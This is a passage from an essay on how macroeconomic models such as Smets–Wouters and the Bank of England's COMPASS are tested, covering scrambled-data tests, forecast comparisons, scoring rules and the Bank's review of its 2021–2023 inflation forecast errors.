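They call the forecasts dismal, but on average forecasts made with the true parameter values were hardly better. The parameters matter more than the forecasts because, if two sets of values forecast equally well but imply different responses to a tax cut, forecast accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

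One of their side results is puzzling. By their figures, parameters fitted to 250 years of data continued for about 12,000 years to match the artificial economy better than should be possible. The quarterly surprises in a linear model are independent, so any such advantage ought to disappear within a few centuries. The calculation may contain an error, and someone should repeat the test.

For their second test, they gave the model real data with the wrong labels. The seven data series can be matched to the model's seven variables in 5,040 ways, only one of which is correct. One of the wrong matches labeled wages as output, output as inflation, inflation as consumption, and consumption as wages. For each of the 5,039 wrong matches, they fitted the model to 200 quarters of data, from 1956 to early 2006, and then forecast the next 51 quarters, to the end of 2018.

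If the theory captures what makes consumption behave differently from wages, the model should perform better with the data series labelled correctly than with nearly all of the wrong labellings. If the theory contributes nothing, about half of the wrong labellings should perform better than the correct one.

| Measure | Swaps that beat the right labels |
|---|---|
| Forecast errors, as average proportional improvement across the series | 38% |
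| Forecast errors, scaled by how much each series varies | 51% |
| Likelihood of the later data | 8% |
| Likelihood of the earlier data, with a penalty for straying from the prior | 0% |

Likelihood is how probable the model made the actual figures. It depends on the central forecast, the width of the forecast range and the links between series. The last row makes the model look better than it should, because Smets and Wouters had chosen the priors with the right labels in mind. The 8% is probably the fairest figure. It is a respectable result for the model, though it narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for ruling out luck.

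The first two rows are less damaging than they look, because the test period contains the 2008 crisis and the slow recovery. The model assumes that output, consumption, investment and real wages all grow along one trend, which McDonald and Shalizi estimated from faster-growing decades. Growth then stayed below that trend, and the model was still forecasting a stronger recovery ten years later. Swapping output into another variable's place probably freed it from the trend. In the best swaps the error for output fell from 2.32 to about 0.4, while the errors for inflation and the interest rate hardly changed. Much of the gain therefore came from avoiding a failure that economists already knew about. Repeating the test on a calmer period would show how much.

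There may also be an error in the data. Edge and Gürkaynak's appendix, which follows Smets and Wouters, multiplies average weekly hours by employment to get total hours. The formula in McDonald and Shalizi's appendix divides by employment instead. If that is more than a misprint, the model was fitted to a distorted series even with the correct labels, and the swapped versions were compared with a weaker baseline than they should have been.

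These objections do not apply to another of their findings, that many parameters barely changed when the labels did. A parameter meant to describe people's tastes should not take the same value whether the model is given data on consumption or on inflation. When it does, the value comes mostly from the prior or the form of the equations rather than from the data. McDonald and Shalizi tested only two models this way, and they acknowledge that the alternatives to DSGE models may have the same flaws.

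Forneron and Qu (2026), in *Fitting Dynamically Misspecified Models*, reached a milder verdict with a different method. Their formal test rejects the Smets–Wouters model's account of consumption because the model gets the volatility and persistence of consumption wrong. They also show how an ordinary fit hides such errors. They generated data from a small model and then fitted a version of it with the wrong rule for the central bank. The usual method still reproduced inflation perfectly, but only by distorting the shocks, so that some shocks the model assumes are unrelated were correlated. Their own method accounted for only about 60% of the variation in inflation, which showed that something was wrong.

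### Five tests and what each can show

A model could face at least five kinds of test, and they are not interchangeable.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering its own parameters from simulated data | Economists could learn the numbers from data of that length | That the economy works like the model |
| Beating scrambled data | The theory adds information about each series | That the theory is right about policy |
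| Published forecasts against simple rivals | The model and its users knew something in advance | How the economy would respond to an untried policy |
| Several outcomes from one measured cause | The mechanism is roughly right for that cause | That anyone could have foreseen the cause |
| Surviving a change of regime | The relationships hold outside the conditions of the original data | That they will hold after the next change |

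The first two tests take few resources and don't require waiting for a recession. A model that fails to recover its own parameters can still forecast, but its users have little reason to trust what it implies about tax or interest rates.

Failing the third test means less in calm years than in turbulent ones. The forecasts should also have been published at the time. Edge and Gürkaynak point out that forecasts made by rerunning a model later are not truly out of sample if economists built the model to explain the period in question. As Reis put it, they had estimated the parameters with data from the 1990s but taken the structure from researchers who had seen data well into the 2000s.

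The fourth test comes closest to what users need for policy advice. House and colleagues ran it when they added austerity to their model of 29 countries. A modeller can usually adjust one number until one outcome fits. If a wrong model has a one in four chance of landing close to each outcome, it has a one in 64 chance of landing close to three unrelated ones. Output, inflation and trade are related, so the real chance is higher, but matching all three by adjustment is still harder than matching one.

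The table applies the tests to models from the earlier cases. A dash means that none of the studies discussed has run the test.

| Model | Own parameters | Scrambled data | Simple rivals | A measured cause | Change of regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smets–Wouters | Misses several | 0% to 51% of swaps do better | Beat a VAR before 2005; poor after 2008 | Implied a stimulus multiplier of about 0.5, probably too low | Failed in 2008 |
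| New York Fed's model with financial frictions | – | – | Level with simple formulas, 2011 to 2016 | – | Right about the slow recovery |
| House and colleagues' model of 29 countries | – | – | No published forecasts | Output, inflation and trade roughly right, after the event | – |
| The VAR that Wieland and Wolters used | Does not apply | – | About level with DSGE models | Does not apply | Failed in 2008 |
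| Godley's sector accounts | – | – | Better than official forecasts in 2007, but too mild | – | Anticipated the downturn |

None of them has faced all five. McDonald and Shalizi note that they seem to have been the first to test the Smets–Wouters model so directly, although other researchers had cited the paper more than 6,300 times.

### Few crises and no reruns

Even researchers willing to test macroeconomic models soon run out of evidence. America has roughly 300 quarters of output figures, and the financial crisis of 2008 was its first on that scale since the 1930s. Researchers also cannot rerun the autumn of 2008 without the bank rescues to see what would have happened.

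Suppose one theory implies that a country has a 4% chance of a financial crisis each year, and another implies 8%. Over 75 years, the first predicts three crises and the second six. Even if the second theory is right, there is about one chance in seven that the country will have three or fewer. Across 14 countries, the theories predict 42 and 84 crises, and it becomes very unlikely that we would confuse them. But this calculation assumes that crises occur independently in each country. In 2008 they occurred in many countries at once, so data from 14 countries provide much less evidence than 14 independent cases would.

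Fen and Undavia (2022), in *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data*, fitted the Smets–Wouters model to pooled data from 27 countries and forecast American growth from the end of 2008 to early 2020. The typical error was on average 24% smaller than when they used American data alone. A version fitted only to the 26 countries other than the United States did at least as well.

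Hashem Pesaran and Ron Smith objected to pooling in 1995, arguing that a parameter averaged over many countries no longer describes any of them. Fen and Undavia reply that using older data from one country has the same drawback. American machinery in 2020 probably wore out at a rate closer to the French rate in 2015 than to the American rate in 1960. Fen and Undavia tested this by dropping the data from before 1995, which affected only three countries, and the forecasts did not get worse.

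Their 24% is less impressive than it sounds, because they fitted the model without priors, and both the American and the pooled versions generally did worse than the model with its original 2007 values. Pooling recovered some of the performance lost by leaving out the priors. That is useful, but it does not show that pooling would improve the model as central banks use it.

They also let a program choose among hundreds of machine-learning methods, using data on growth, consumption and unemployment from 50 countries. The program's forecasts were more accurate than those of every economic model they tried at four of five horizons. One quarter ahead, its typical error was 1.97 points, against 2.79 for the Smets–Wouters model and 1.86 for professional forecasters, who had to work without later revisions to the data. If models were judged only by their forecasts, this program would rank first.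 But it contains no households or firms, so nobody could use it to work out what a tax cut would do.

Another remedy is to run the same policy through many models. Volker Wieland and colleagues built a public database of more than 50, including ones from the IMF, the European Central Bank and the Fed, as they explained on VoxEU. A researcher can test a new model against established ones, or look for a policy that works tolerably in most of them. In November 2010, Jean-Claude Trichet warned against "relying on a single tool, methodology or paradigm". Comparing models protects against the quirks of any one of them, but less so against a mistake that most of them share, such as leaving out banks, as most did in 2008.

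The third remedy is to publish probabilities and keep score. Potter recommends stating every forecast as a range of outcomes, revising it as news arrives and holding a post-mortem afterwards. For yes-or-no events there is a standard measure, the Brier score, which is the average of:

(stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. For booms that are followed by a crisis 40% of the time, a forecaster who always says 40% scores 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. One who always says 7%, as if nothing unusual were happening, scores about 0.35, and one who is always certain of a crisis scores 0.6. The score therefore favors an accurate probability over false confidence in either direction. Potter adds that it treats a false alarm and a missed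 recession as equally bad, which few central bankers would.

Sims made a similar suggestion for whole models. A DSGE model produces a range as well as a central forecast, so its users can count how often the outcome falls outside the 90% range. If that happens a third of the time, the model's ranges are too narrow, even if its central forecasts are as accurate as any others.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

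Edge and Gürkaynak predicted in 2010 that modellers would add a financial sector and the zero lower bound, and that the new models would better explain the last recession. They wrote that the real test would be the next business cycle. The surge in inflation after the Covid pandemic came close to such a test, since prices moved far more than in the calm years, from which economists had learned so little.

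In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of the year and then fall towards its 2% target. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tries to explain the miss.

Much of the error came from energy. The Bank takes its path for gas prices from financial markets instead of forecasting it, and by the summer of 2022 that path was 77% below the actual price, mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In *Central reservations*, a 2026 speech, Alan Taylor, who sits on the committee that sets British interest rates, calls such forecasts "what-if" exercises, which will naturally miss when their assumptions do not come true.

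On its own this defence could excuse almost any error. The staff tested it by putting the actual energy prices into COMPASS, their DSGE model, and rerunning the August 2021 forecast. This closed about half the gap, or four points, and they attribute most of the rest to other global causes, such as blocked supply chains. Feeding in a measured cause is the right kind of test. But after the surge they had improved the way COMPASS treats energy, and they ran the test on that version. It therefore shows what the improved model can explain, not what the 2021 model would have forecast with perfect knowledge of gas prices.

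The later errors are harder to excuse. From 2022 to 2025 inflation was on average 3.9 points above the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts, and the staff accept that outside shocks cannot fully explain how long it stayed high. To find the cause, they used the test that Blanchard and Leigh had applied to austerity. If inflation keeps exceeding the forecast when wages rise as expected, the forecasters have probably underestimated the effect of wages on prices. The results suggest that the Bank underestimated both this effect and how far low unemployment raises inflation. It may also have underestimated how strongly and quickly higher interest rates bring inflation down. The staff warn that the findings are sensitive to the choice of years.

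They also compared the Bank's record with rivals' records. A figure above 1 in the table means the rival's typical error from 2015 to 2025 was larger than the Bank's.

| Forecast of inflation | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula using only past inflation | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| VAR | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| COMPASS without staff judgment | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
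| Outside forecasters | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Bank's inflation forecasts were a little better than most rivals' a year ahead. At two and three years, where monetary policy has most of its effect, a formula using only past inflation did equally well. For unemployment, a similar formula beat the Bank up to a year ahead, partly because the government kept changing the end date of its furlough scheme. The COMPASS row favours the model, since staff produced it with the version they adopted in 2025. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2026) also concludes that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks despite the recent errors. This shows that the Bank was no worse than others, but that is a low standard when everyone's forecasts missed.

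Judging models only by the inflation surge would reward anyone who predicts extreme inflation every year. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, as *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* notes, and Bezemer's list had the same weakness.

A model's inflation forecasts after a shock, such as a war, are a better test of it than whether it predicted the shock. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) compares a model that uses detailed price data with one that uses only past inflation. Neither predicted the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022, which both treated as the result of unforecastable shocks. A year ahead, the detailed model then correctly predicted a gradual fall in 2023 and 2024, while the simple one predicted that inflation would stay high. Once inflation settled, the simple model began to do better again.

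These errors led the Bank to ask Ben Bernanke for an independent review in July 2023. An earlier Bank of England review of the Monetary Policy Committee's forecasting, in 2012, had judged its forecasting tools fundamentally "sound". Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that accuracy had worsened about as much at other major central banks, but he still called for an overhaul of COMPASS. He recommended that staff regularly examine their large errors and the parts of the models that might have caused them. He also wanted the Bank to give less prominence to its central forecast, use more alternative scenarios and drop its fan chart, which showed the range of likely outcomes as widening bands. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of his recommendations. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke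 Report on Economic Forecasting*, welcomed what they called its diplomatic exposure of "deep-seated failings" and pointed out further failings.

Besides changing its equations, the Bank has since changed the status of its published forecast, which used to represent the committee's best collective judgment and is now a "reasonable baseline" that a majority accepts. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) has a section on risks and sensitivities and an annex of policy simulations. The evaluation of January 2026 followed directly from Bernanke's advice, and the staff published their data and code with it so outsiders can check the comparisons and add rival models.

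Moving from fan charts to scenarios makes forecasts harder to test, though. Anyone can count how often inflation fell outside a fan chart's bands, but a scenario without a probability can't be checked that way. It can still be tested if the Bank publishes what it expects to happen in each case. In August 2022, for example, the Bank assumed in its central forecast that energy prices would stay very high, and also worked through a scenario in which they fell as markets expected. Once energy prices are known, researchers can compare inflation with the path for the scenario whose energy prices were closer to the actual ones. The difference is then an error in the model or the judgment behind it, rather than in the assumption about energy prices.
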